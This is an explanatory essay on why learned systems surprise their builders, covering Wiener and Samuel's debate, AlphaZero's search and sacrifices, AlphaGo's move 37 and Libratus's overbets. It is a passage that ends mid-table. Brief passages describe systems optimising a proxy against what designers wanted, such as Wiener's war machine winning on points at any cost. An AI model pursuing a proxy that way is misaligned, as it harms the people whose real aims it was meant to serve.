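# Surprising behaviour of machine-learning systems in games, recommendation, driving and other everyday uses

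## Why can a learned system surprise the people who built it?

In machine learning, programmers leave part of a program's behaviour open, and a computation on data or on the results of trial and error fills it in. The program can therefore surprise the people who built it. Such programs play board games, order the posts in social-media feeds and drive cars, and their surprises sometimes serve the designers' aims. In March 2016 DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played move 37 of a game against the champion Lee Sedol, and professional commentators at first suspected it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. Other surprises presumably do not serve the designers' aims, as when a social-media feed favoured posts that its own users disliked and a driverless taxi steered into a closed lane.

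### What the design settles and what training settles

An engineer who builds a learned system starts with its architecture, the plan of its parts, how they connect and how they compute, which is fixed before training. Training then adjusts the parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour. This requires training data, such as a record of games or a log of clicks, and a training objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down, such as the number of games won or clicks correctly predicted. If the system acts, as a game program or a car does, training produces a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions. Some systems learn their policy by copying recorded human actions (imitation learning). Others try actions, receive a numerical reward and adjust (reinforcement learning).

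A toy chess program shows how little we can infer about a system's policy from its architecture. The program scores each option by adding w1 × material and w2 × mobility, where material is the gain or loss in pieces and mobility is the gain or loss in available moves. It plays the option with the higher score. Option A wins a pawn but cramps the pieces, so its values are +1 for material and −4 for mobility. Option B wins nothing but frees the pieces a little, so its values are 0 and +2.

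| Weights (w1, w2) | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 | A |
| (1, 0.3) | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 | B |

Both rows use the same design. When w1 is 1, the two options tie if 1 − 4w2 = 2w2, which gives w2 = 1/6. Raising w2 from 0.16 to 0.17 is therefore enough to make the program leave the pawn instead of taking it. The formula in the source code leaves w1 and w2 blank, so someone reading it can't tell which move the program will choose.

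Programs much like this existed more than sixty years ago. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) described game programs that assign numerical weights to pieces won or lost, mobility and similar factors, then choose the move that scores highest. Their opponents found them rigid. The learning version periodically stops playing to work out which weights would have best matched the games won, as opposed to those lost or drawn, then resumes with the new weights. Because the weights depend on the record of games, two teams could run identical code on different records and end up with one program of each kind in the table.

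The architecture limits what a system can learn. A formula with a single w2 for the whole game cannot give mobility little weight in the opening and decisive weight at the end, whatever the data. Wiener reported this kind of weakness in the checkers programs of his day, which played well until few pieces were left and then played the ending badly, because they used one strategy throughout. Training on more games would not have fixed this. He suggested a separate search for a policy to use once the opponent had few pieces left, which would change the design.

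In the toy program, anyone can predict the move by looking at two weights. A modern neural network has millions or billions of parameters, and none of them has a label such as "mobility". Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) observe in their review *Machine behaviour* that the code specifying a model's architecture and training can be simple, while the resulting model is so complex that even its makers struggle to interpret how it produces its outputs.

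### From the wish to the behaviour

Suppose a company wants a chess program that gives beginners a good practice game. The engineers can't express "a good practice game" as a number, so they choose something they can count, such as games won. That count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. A program that beats every beginner in fifteen moves scores perfectly on the proxy without giving beginners good practice. This mismatch exists before training starts. Wiener's own example was a bottle factory that its owner sets to maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

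A reward also conveys very little about what the person giving it wants. In a paper on whether machines can think, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, reckoned that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed, roughly, the total number given (Turing, 1950). A win or a loss at the end of a chess game, for example, conveys very little about what made the game worth playing.

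More of what the builders intended can be lost between the stated objective and the policy. Training searches for parameters that do well on the objective over the available data, which are finite and often flawed. If the freer side won most of the games in a small record for reasons unrelated to freedom, training still raises w2. Many weightings may also fit the record equally well but lead to different choices outside it, a problem called underspecification. Even an objective that captures what the builders want can lead to methods that nobody had in mind. Rahwan and colleagues mention reinforcement-learning trading programs that, when trained to maximise long-term profit, can learn peculiar short-term strategies from their own past actions and the market's responses.

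A learned policy can also surprise its builders once it is in use. The situations it meets may differ from those in its training, which engineers call distribution shift. Rahwan and colleagues give the example of a program used in parole decisions to score how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, and ask how it will behave on cases that diverge substantially from its training data. Behaviour also depends on the rest of the machine and on other systems. Whether a driverless car changes lanes well depends on the resolution of its sensors, the accuracy of its object detector and the response of its steering, as well as on the policy that picks the manoeuvre. Trading programs react to one another faster than any human trader can follow, and their interaction has contributed to flash crashes, sudden collapses in market prices that studying any one program alone might never have revealed.

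The right remedy depends on which of these points the intention was lost at, and a remedy for one problem can make another worse. More training would help a chess program trained on too few games, but it would make the beginners' program worse, because that program already wins too often.

Surprise also depends on who is looking. AlphaGo's move startled Go professionals, but its designers had set out to beat such players, so they had reason to expect some moves that no professional would choose, even if they couldn't predict which. Designers can also be surprised by things that experts already know. Any strong checkers player could have told a programmer that the endgame calls for different play. Users usually know least. Someone who wonders why a certain post is at the top of her feed has probably never learned what the training objective was, and the behaviour that baffles her may be familiar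 to the engineers who maintain the feed.

People outside the company also have difficulty telling whether a behaviour was learned at all. Rahwan and colleagues point out that firms commonly keep their code, models and data secret, so in many settings outsiders can see only the inputs and outputs. They add that a driverless car's behaviour develops through software, hardware changes and upgrades that the maker sends out after the car is on the road. A bystander filming the taxi in the closed lane cannot tell whether it followed a learned policy, a hand-written rule or an out-of-date map.

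### Lovelace, Turing, Wiener and Samuel

The question of whether a machine can surprise its maker is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a set of notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. In Note G, reproduced in the notebook *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she cautions readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and it could follow an analysis but not anticipate a new truth. Quotations tend to stop there, but the wiki page Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine* has a longer extract, in which she says the engine would probably influence science indirectly, because arranging formulas for it would show the relations between them in a new light. Lovelace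 therefore expected people to learn new things by preparing work for the engine, but she credited those discoveries to the people.

Turing responded to her remark in 1950. He allowed that she had no evidence that machines could do better, but noted that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, one that can imitate any other digital machine if it has enough storage and speed. If some digital machine could originate something, then in principle so could Babbage's. He then turned to a version of the objection that he thought easier to answer directly, that a machine can never take us by surprise. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he replied. He explained that he would calculate in a hurry, assume that the voltage at one point ought to equal the voltage at another, and forget the assumption before the experiment proved it wrong. He thought the objection rested on a fallacy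 to which philosophers and mathematicians are prone, the belief that a mind that knows a fact also knows all its consequences.

This argument shows only that a machine can follow its rules exactly and still do something its builder did not foresee. A long division can surprise someone in the same way. Turing expected his critic to say that the surprise came from a creative act of Turing's own and did the machine no credit. He answered that finding something surprising takes just as much of a creative act when the surprise comes from a man or a book.

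In his pages on learning machines, Turing proposed writing a program for something like a child's mind and then educating it, partly by rewards and punishments. He asked how learning could change a machine's rules if those rules completely describe how it will react, whatever happens to it. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules, which are valid temporarily, and he invited the reader to compare the Constitution of the United States. In present-day terms, the architecture and training procedure stay fixed while the parameters change.

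When Wiener lectured on the subject in December 1959, learning programs already played chess at the level of a fair amateur. In checkers, after ten to twenty hours of play and instruction, they were markedly better than the person who had programmed them, and their opponents found originality both in their tactics and in how they weighted their strategy. Wiener concluded that such machines are not under the completely effective control of their makers. He granted that people can perhaps, in principle, eventually understand any machine they build. But he worried that because a machine works faster than its operators think, it may be too late to stop it by the time they understand what it is doing.

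Wiener then extended his argument from checkers to nuclear war. A machine for push-button war would have to be trained on war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. If the game's rules for victory did not match what the country actually wanted, the machine might well produce a policy that won on points and sacrificed everything else, including national survival. He therefore demanded that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The historian Sungook Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, treats the article as a sign of a new conception of people and machines in that decade, and summarizes it as a warning that such machines would probably do anything for a nominal victory. This summary leaves out Wiener's condition that the rules of the game differ from the wishes of the people who set it. Wiener was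 also extrapolating from checkers and gave no example of the harm he feared.

Wiener's critic, Arthur Samuel of IBM, had written one of the best-known learning programs for checkers. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* reported that a version that learned by rote, storing positions as it met them, became a better-than-average novice after storing some 53,000. It was strongest in the opening and the endgame but played aimlessly in between. Wiener had described nearly the opposite weakness, so where a program went wrong depended heavily on how it learned.

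Samuel's rebuttal appeared in *Science* in September 1960, four months after Wiener's article in the same journal. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the odd malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. In his view, any intentions it seems to show belong to the programmer, who either specified them in advance or supplied rules for deriving subsidiary intentions from them. Wiener had already described almost the same claim about nothing new coming out as the popular attitude he wanted his readers to give up. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* presents Samuel as an industry man pushing back against a famous scientist. That description undersells him, because hardly anyone alive had more experience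 with a program that learned.

The toy program helps show where Samuel and Wiener disagree. Suppose training sets w2 at 0.3 and the program declines the pawn. Samuel is right that nothing magical produced the number, since it came from a procedure the programmer wrote and games she supplied. But she did not know the number beforehand and may never have thought about mobility in that position, so calling the refusal her "subsidiary intention" stretches the word "intention" a long way. Samuel is arguing about where behaviour comes from, and Wiener hardly differs from him on that. Wiener's concern is whether the designer can foresee the behaviour in time, and tracing it back to the programmer afterwards does not settle that.

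Samuel's view had not softened two decades later. Commenting on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged the fears largely unjustified. His judgment is weak evidence about learning machines, because very few of the computers in use by 1981 learned anything. His other complaint, that people who take Wiener's line blame the computer for man's failings, has held up better. He approved of Wiener's own 1952 remark that the dangers of the machine are those of our own stupidities in material form. The bottle factory fits that description well, because its owner gave a bad order.

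### Studying machines by watching them

Designers cannot always deduce what a learned system will do, but they can observe it. Rahwan and colleagues want a science that studies machines somewhat as ethologists study animals, by observing their behaviour in the surroundings where it occurs. They argue that the people who study these systems now are mostly the people who build them, and that builders ask whether a system performs its task, such as whether a classifier reaches its benchmark or a game program wins. Passing such tests does not show what else a program does. They add that engineers seldom have training in experimental method or in drawing causal conclusions from observation, while behavioural scientists seldom have the expertise to judge an algorithm.

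Even someone with full access to a system's code may be unable to predict its output, so trade secrecy is not the only obstacle. Failures often stem partly from the data or how people collected them, which the code does not show. Some behaviour arises only when the system interacts with the world and other programs. Even when mathematicians can describe a solution exactly, the description may be too long for anyone to understand. An algorithm may also change its own surroundings, as when a shop's recommendations influence what customers buy and those purchases then affect later recommendations.

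"Machine behaviour" organises the field around four kinds of question that Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of ethology, asked about animal behaviour. Each can also be asked about a machine's behaviour, such as a driverless car's aggressive overtaking.

- **Mechanism** concerns what produces the manoeuvre now: the driving policy, the sensors that feed it, and the traffic that sets it off.
- **Development** is about how the car came to behave this way. Engineers may have built it in, the training data may have contained many such manoeuvres, or the system may have acquired it from its own experience.
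- **Function** asks what keeps the behaviour going. Perhaps buyers like a brisk car. The authors' own example is that cars which do not put their passengers first may sell badly if no regulator steps in.
- **Evolution** covers the history behind it, such as libraries of code that passed from one company to another, or early design choices that later engineers inherited.

The answers complement one another. A bird's song, for example, depends on both what the bird learned and the history of its species. Rahwan and colleagues think that computer science has made real progress on mechanism and development but has paid less attention to function and evolution, which require looking outside the machine. A website that does not optimise for engagement (recorded user actions such as clicks, replies and viewing time) may lose out to one that does, in which case the market partly explains the feed's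 behaviour. Rahwan and colleagues also note several limits to the comparison with animals. Animals inherit once, from two parents, whereas an algorithm has a designer with an aim. A single software update can also give millions of cars a new behaviour, so observations made before the update may no longer apply.

A researcher can test one system under many conditions, or many systems under the same condition, for example by sending identical advertisements to several platforms and comparing who sees them. Researchers can also study groups of machines, and machines and people together. Randomised experiments are central to the proposal because they can show which changes in the input change the behaviour.

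Turing described a program whose behaviour is hard to predict from observation. He set it up on the Manchester computer using only 1,000 units of storage, and it answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the answer to a number they had not tried. A driving policy is easier to predict because it mostly does similar things in similar situations, so a patient observer can find the regularities. But those regularities are not guaranteed to hold in a situation nobody has tested.

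People observing a system from outside also learn little about how its behaviour developed. Rahwan and colleagues want to know whether a given behaviour comes from the training data, the algorithm or the two in combination. The direct way to find out is to change one, keep the other fixed and retrain the system, which only someone with the code, the data and the computers can do.

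## What did chess, Go and poker programs play that experts did not expect?

Games are a good place to look for surprising learned behaviour because the rules are fixed, the results are public and every move is recorded, so experts can argue over one strange move for years. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which left an especially full record, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by self-play, or playing against itself. In chess, it gave up material for advantages that could take more than twenty moves to appear.

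### How AlphaZero picks a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives each legal move a prior, P, roughly the probability that a search would choose it. It also gives the position a value, v, which estimates the final result from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that they supplied the rules of each game and the grid of the board, but no piece values, opening moves or endgame tables.

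The search explores continuations one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the position on the board and follows moves down a tree until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates it, and the search adds the value to a running average for every move on the path, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves. That running average is the move's Q. At each step on the way down, the search takes the move with the highest score on this formula:

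Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that took this move, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. A move with a high prior gets a boost that shrinks as its visits accumulate, so the search relies on the priors at first and on its own results later. When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, ran 1,600 simulations per move in about 0.4 seconds, according to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college.

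In training, AlphaZero plays both sides, with 800 simulations per move. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity, known as the loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to move a, p(a) is the network's prior for that move, and θ stands for the network's parameters. The squared difference is large when the network's predicted result was far from the actual one. The sum penalises the network for giving low priors to moves the search visited often. The λ term adds a small penalty for large parameters, which makes the network less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. The adjusted network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats.

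Turing thought that a pupil can learn very little from a single reward. AlphaZero partly made up for this by playing 44 million games of chess in nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. The network was also trained to match the share of the search's visits that each move received, so it had something to learn from in every position as well as the result at the end.

Researchers were surprised that DeepMind could use the same network architecture for chess, shogi and Go, with separately trained parameters for each game. Go suits this kind of network because a local pattern of stones works the same way all over the board. Chess fits less well, because a pawn's moves depend on its rank and a queen can cross the whole board at once. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls the result surprising and concludes that the games' move patterns do not differ enough to need different kinds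 of program.

### Which surprises can the search find?

A made-up search shows how the formula treats unusual moves. In this example, c is 1.5 and 1,600 simulations have passed through the position, so √N is 40. Of those simulations, 1,400 tried a favourite move and none tried two other moves, so Q starts at 0 for both.

| Move | Q | P | n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1,400 | 0.5 + 24/1,401 ≈ 0.52 |
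| Unusual move | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Very unusual move | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.006 |

The search tries the unusual move next. If the network values the resulting position at 0.8, the move's score rises to 0.8 + 0.6/2 = 1.1, and the search immediately tries it again. If the value is −0.2, the score drops to 0.1 and the search returns to the favourite.

The search does not test the very unusual move, because it would need about eleven million simulations to try it once if the favourite's score stayed near 0.5. The program would therefore not play that move even if it were the best on the board. When AlphaZero surprises a grandmaster in a match, it does so with a move that its network had already rated as plausible. The search can change the network's ranking of plausible moves, but it can hardly ever choose a move that the network has almost ruled out.

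Training can overcome this because AlphaZero adds random noise to the move priors for the current position during self-play. If the noise lifts a move's prior from 0.0001 to 0.01, the search tries the move, and visits it more often if it turns out well. Suppose the move receives a quarter of the visits while the network's prior for it is still 0.01. Its part of the loss is then −0.25 × ln 0.01 ≈ 1.15. Raising the prior to 0.25 would cut that to about 0.35, so training pushes the prior up, and in later games the search tries the move without the noise. Because the noise applies only to the current position, the search may miss a sacrifice that depends on a very unusual follow-up several moves deep until training games have reached that follow-up.

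David Silver, who led the work, described self-play in much the same way in a 2020 interview that *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints. He said the process repeatedly tries things, keeps what works and accumulates millions of "micro discoveries", so nobody should be surprised when such systems find things that people do not know.

### Why it gives up pawns and pushes others

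Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program of the time, scored positions with a much larger version of the toy formula for material and mobility. Its programmers listed features such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety, and set their weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. AlphaZero's loss has no term for material, so extra pieces matter only as far as they help to predict the result.

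Two invented chess positions show how predicting results can differ from counting material. In the first, White is two pawns down but wins 60 per cent of games, draws 30 and loses 10. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, White's expected result is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. In the second, White is a pawn up but wins only 10 per cent, draws 85 and loses 5, for an expected result of 0.05. A program that counts material rates the second position higher, while a network that has learned to predict results rates the first higher, and can do so long before White's advantage shows up in the material count.

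The same reasoning applies to AlphaZero's habit of pushing its rook's pawn, the pawn at the edge of the board. AlphaZero played White in eight of the published games from the 2017 match. Its h-file pawn reached the fourth rank in all eight, and by move 25 in six of them. The push wins nothing by itself and often weakens the cover around White's own king. But it can also restrict the opposing king for the rest of the game, which will raise v if such positions went on to win in self-play. DeepMind selected those games, however, so they are better evidence that AlphaZero favoured the move than of how often it worked.

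One of them starts with White giving up a pawn in a way human masters had tried before, and ends with White two pawns ahead.

| Moves | What AlphaZero (White) does | White's pawn balance |
|---|---|---|
| 7–9 | Pushes a pawn to d5, loses two pawns there and takes one back | −1 |
| 12–15 | Puts a knight on d6, trades it for a bishop and loses another pawn | −2 |
| 17 | Pushes the rook's pawn to h4 | −2 |
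| 18–20 | Leaves a knight for Black's queen to take, and takes a bishop in return | −2 |
| 21–35 | Brings queen, bishops and rooks towards Black's king, with no captures by either side | −2 |
| 36–39 | Wins two pawns in a series of exchanges that removes the queens | 0 |
| 42–47 | Captures on g5 with the rook's pawn and advances it to g6, next to Black's king | 0 |
| 50–51 | Trades bishop for knight and wins a pawn | +1 |
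| 66–70 | Takes one more pawn, and the game ends | +2 |

By move 21, White has two bishops aimed at the centre, while Black's two knights stand on a6 and b7, far from their king. Black is still two pawns ahead. White regains the pawns only at move 39, so at move 15 a program that counted only material would have had to look 24 moves ahead to see White break even. The White pawn that moved to h4 at move 17 reaches g6 thirty moves later and takes two squares away from Black's king. This does not prove that the sacrifice was sound, since a better defender might have kept the pawns.

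In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues suggested that AlphaZero evaluated positions more fluidly and with more sensitivity to context than rule-based programs did. They inferred this from some of its games, which don't show what the network represents internally.

How strange AlphaZero's chess looked depended on what people compared it with. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive and a strong chess player, called the style alien. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) quotes Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, who found it dynamic and much like his own. It also quotes the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who had studied thousands of the games and compared them to the lost notebooks of a great player from the past. So Kasparov and Sadler saw a break with other chess programs more than with human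 chess. The reaction in shogi was sharper. Yoshiharu Habu, one of the game's greatest champions, said that AlphaZero moved its king to the centre of the board against all theory and somehow stayed in control. Much of AlphaZero's chess was also familiar, and in self-play it arrived on its own at each of the twelve openings that people play most.

### Was the match against Stockfish fair?

Several chess experts said in December 2017 that AlphaZero had beaten a weakened version of Stockfish, which would make its sacrifices less significant. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, called the match conditions strange. Stockfish had a fixed minute per move, so it could not use its code for saving time for critical positions. It also had far too little memory for the number of processor threads it was running, and the version was a year old. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained about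 the hardware, and others pointed out that Stockfish played without an opening book, the store of prepared first moves that its developers had tuned it to use.

DeepMind answered with a longer match under tournament conditions, which it published a year later.

| | 2017 preprint | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
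| Stockfish's memory for searched positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's share of the points | 64% | 57.45% |

Romstad was right that there would be many more draws under normal conditions. The proportion rose from 72 to 84 per cent. AlphaZero's margin shrank, but it still won 155 games and lost 6. Silver and colleagues also report that it beat a newer version of Stockfish, beat a version with a strong opening book, and won matches in which it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions per second, while Stockfish searched about 60 million.

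The complaint about hardware is hard to settle because each program ran on the kind of machine it was designed for, and Stockfish could not have used AlphaZero's chips. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so outsiders could not repeat the match. Volunteers instead built Leela Chess Zero from the published description. It competed with Stockfish at roughly equal strength for some time, which is good independent evidence that the method works.

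Stockfish's developers then adopted AlphaZero's idea of a learned evaluation but kept their own search. In 2020 they added a small neural network to evaluate positions, and they later removed the handwritten evaluation. Their search, called alpha-beta, assumes best play by both sides and skips lines that cannot affect the choice. Stockfish has since pulled ahead of Leela. This fits a forecast by Larry Kaufman, a rival developer, that the strongest program would probably combine a neural network with alpha-beta search. It is harder to reconcile with the 2017 preprint, in which Silver and colleagues suggested that AlphaZero's search might be what let it use a network effectively. They reasoned that averaging over many positions cancels the network's errors, while alpha-beta passes the largest error up to the top of the search tree.

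### Move 37 and the discarded corner patterns

AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, learned first from human games and then from self-play. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, it played move 37, a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. Silver said in the interview that Go players learn from an early age to play this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Playing it that high lets the opponent take a wide strip of territory along the edge, which players had thought was too much to give up.

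Marc Lanctot, who had helped build AlphaGo, was watching in DeepMind's London office and wrote down his memories for Dharna and colleagues. Lucas Baker, a colleague who knew both Go and the program well, was explaining the match to the room. The move surprised Baker, who paused and then tried to work out aloud why the program had played it. The group spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be. Lanctot says he did not grasp how unexpected the move was until he saw the public's reaction, which included articles about it and T-shirts in its honour.

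Lanctot's account shows that the builders could not explain the move either, even though they had all the code, but he was recalling events from ten years earlier. Silver's claim that the move won the game is harder to assess, because nobody can replay the game against Lee without it.

Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's own estimate may have been quite different, because self-play had made it play differently from humans. In the made-up search above, a move with a prior as low as 0.0001 would not have been visited at all. Lee also played a move to which DeepMind gives the same odds, move 78 of the fourth game, and it won him his only game of the match.

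AlphaGo Zero, which came next, had no human games to learn from, so its games show what a program can find through self-play alone. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) tracks the joseki, or standard corner sequences, that it played during training. After 10 hours, it preferred a weak corner move. At 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, which is also common among professionals. It later dropped that sequence for a new variation. Silver said that over 40 days of training the program found all the joseki that people used, then discarded some of them in favour of its own.

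The program found the human patterns and then stopped playing them as it grew stronger, which is reasonable evidence that its novelties were better, at least for a player of its strength. If it had never found the human patterns, its novelties might have shown only that it had missed them. A person who plays the same variation without the program's follow-up may do worse with it.

### The overbets of Libratus

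In poker, the program Libratus surprised experts by betting far more than the pot, a play they knew but had dismissed. Noam Brown led the development of Libratus, which beat top professionals in 2017 at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, where a player may bet all of his chips at any time. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Brown explains that people size their bets relative to the pot. With 100 dollars in the pot, a professional might bet between 25 and 100 dollars, or 150 if feeling adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around 10,000. A professional holding the second-best possible hand would spend five minutes deciding whether to call.

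Such a bet can make sense because the larger a bet is, the more often it can be a bluff without giving the opponent a profitable call. Suppose the pot holds 100 dollars, the program bets B dollars, and its opponent holds a hand that beats every bluff but loses to every genuine bet. Calling risks B to win 100 + B. If a fraction b of these bets are bluffs, calling breaks even when b(100 + B) = (1 − b)B, which gives b = B/(100 + 2B). For a bet of 100 dollars, b is one third. For a bet of 10,000 dollars, it is 49.8 per cent.

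At the end of each day, Brown's team gave the professionals a log of every hand Libratus had held, including those it would normally have kept hidden, but the professionals still lost. The formula also helps to explain why. If a player mixes bluffs and strong hands in the right proportion, an opponent gains little by learning that proportion, because calling and folding earn the same on average.

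Brown says that strong players had ignored overbets because bad players make them, betting all their chips for no reason. The professionals had seen bets that large before, but not made with the right hands. Libratus worked out its strategy largely through self-play, so the bet's poor reputation did not influence it.

### What the human players took over

Brown says that professionals now routinely train with poker programs and that overbets have become much more popular at high stakes. Silver says that top Go players now study AlphaGo Zero's joseki. Both men built the programs they praise, and neither gives figures to support these claims.

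In a systematic study of Go, Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong program to grade decisions that professional players had made over several decades. They found that the decisions improved after superhuman programs appeared, and that players made more moves that nobody had recorded before. Lanctot attributes the improvement to the programs' creative moves. That is plausible, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of those moves from other changes in how professionals train. A player who memorises a program's openings will also score well when a program does the grading, whether or not he understands them. Even so, the grades deserve more weight than commentators' opinions, because in ordinary play the best Go programs are far stronger than any professional.

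Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy, has given a more detailed account of what he borrowed from a program's play and what he rejected. Players of Diplomacy command the armies and fleets of European powers before the First World War. Meta's program Diplodocus (2022) played a version in which players cannot talk to each other. Zijlstra, who also helped Meta develop a related program, told Dharna and colleagues that Diplodocus, playing England, once abandoned its entire homeland and with it the ability to build new units. It later retook the homeland and finished in a very strong position. As Germany, traditionally a land power, it built fleets and left its western border weak, and most opponents playing France did not attack.

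When under attack, Zijlstra now heads for easily defended regions instead of guarding his home. He still won't play the full German opening, even though he suspects it would raise his average result, because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. Dharna and colleagues connect this with the training objective. A program that maximises its expected result takes any risk that improves the average, while experienced people keep a safety margin. If they are right, some of these surprises arise because the program is trained for a slightly different goal from the one people play for, and a player who copies the program also adopts its approach to risk.

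### A surprise that was probably a bug

An unexpected move from a strong program can also result from a bug. In May 1997 Kasparov won the opening game of his rematch against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, in 45 moves. On the 44th, Deep Blue made a rook move that seemed to have no purpose. According to later accounts, a bug had prevented the program from selecting a move, so it had used a fail-safe. Kasparov and his helpers reportedly took the move as a sign that the machine had calculated much further ahead than they had thought possible.

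The next day Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and played a quiet bishop move instead. The move was strong, and Kasparov found it so unlike a computer's that he accused IBM of human interference. He resigned that game, but analysts later found that he could probably have drawn it because one of Deep Blue's last moves was a mistake. Over the two games, one of the best players in history had trouble telling apart a meaningless move, an excellent one and a blunder.

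Deep Blue's evaluation consisted of features that programmers and grandmasters had written by hand, so neither its good surprise nor its bad one depended on a self-taught network. In Seoul, people made the opposite mistake when they took AlphaGo's move 37 for an operator's error. A move's strangeness is poor evidence of its cause, and records of the search are better. Silver and colleagues published one for a position from a game against Stockfish, showing AlphaZero's most-visited lines after 100 simulations and at stages up to a million. The program looked at one pawn move and eventually played another. Such a record can at least show whether a move came from the search or from a fail-safe.

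### Predicting the win without the moves

Anyone who had seen the earlier results could have predicted that AlphaZero would win its thousand-game match in 2018. The Elo scale, used to rate chess players and programs, allows this kind of prediction by turning the difference between two ratings into an expected score. It uses no information about how either side plays, so nobody could have used it to predict a particular move, such as a rook's pawn going to h4 on move 17.

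Anyone who could predict AlphaZero's move in every position, without running a copy of the program, could play those moves and be as strong as AlphaZero. A weaker player must therefore fail to foresee some of the moves, but can still be confident about the result, because training kept whatever led to wins and the program's record shows that this worked. That confidence is greater for a long match than for a single game, since the best guess for any one game against Stockfish was a draw, and Lee won one game against AlphaGo. It also extends only to what training rewarded. In chess, Go and poker, that was winning, which is what the designers wanted. Where a score stands in for something else, designers can be confident that a program will score highly and still have little idea whether they will like how it does so.

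## Do these programs understand the game as well as their play suggests?

A program could win at chess because it has learned things that hold throughout the game, such as why an exposed king is a liability, or because it has learned a great many narrow habits that suit the positions it usually meets. The results would look much the same either way, so researchers have looked inside the networks, where they have found human chess concepts, ideas that were new to grandmasters and a limited kind of planning. Other researchers have trained opponents to find weaknesses, and those opponents beat superhuman Go programs with a manoeuvre that people find easy to handle.

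Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, but researchers can test parts of it. A network that understands king safety should hold information about it, use that information when choosing a move, and still judge king safety correctly in unfamiliar positions. Most of the studies test only one of these three things.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

When AlphaZero's network evaluates a chess position, each of its 20 layers computes 16,384 numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's output. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, and in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) asked whether its activations still contained the ideas that human chess players use.

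Their tool was a probe, a small separate model that tries to read a concept off the activations. A concept here is any function of the position. "Does the side to move have both bishops?" gives 1 or 0, while Stockfish's rating of king safety gives a number on a scale. For a concept of the second sort, the probe computes a weighted sum:

g = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

The z's are the activations at one layer, and the w's and b belong to the probe. The researchers fitted the w's and b on up to 100,000 positions from human games, without changing AlphaZero's parameters, and tested the probe on 30,000 other positions. They also penalised large weights, which pushes most weights to zero. The probe has to be this simple because a more powerful one might learn to work out king safety itself, and we could then infer nothing about AlphaZero from its success.

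The score for such a probe, r², is 1 minus the probe's squared errors divided by the squared errors from always guessing the average, so a perfect probe gets 1 and guessing the average gets 0. McGrath and colleagues reported in their 2021 preprint that r² for Stockfish's overall rating of a position passed 0.75 after ten layers of a well-trained network, which means the probe's squared errors were less than a quarter of those from guessing. Probes for many concepts did badly on the raw board and on a network with random parameters. The positions of the pieces already contain the information needed to work out king safety, and training had put it into a form from which a weighted sum could calculate the answer.

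The researchers had saved copies of the network throughout a million training steps, so they could also see when it learned each concept. They then predicted the network's evaluation from a few concepts to see how much weight each one carried.

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space begin to help predict the network's evaluation |
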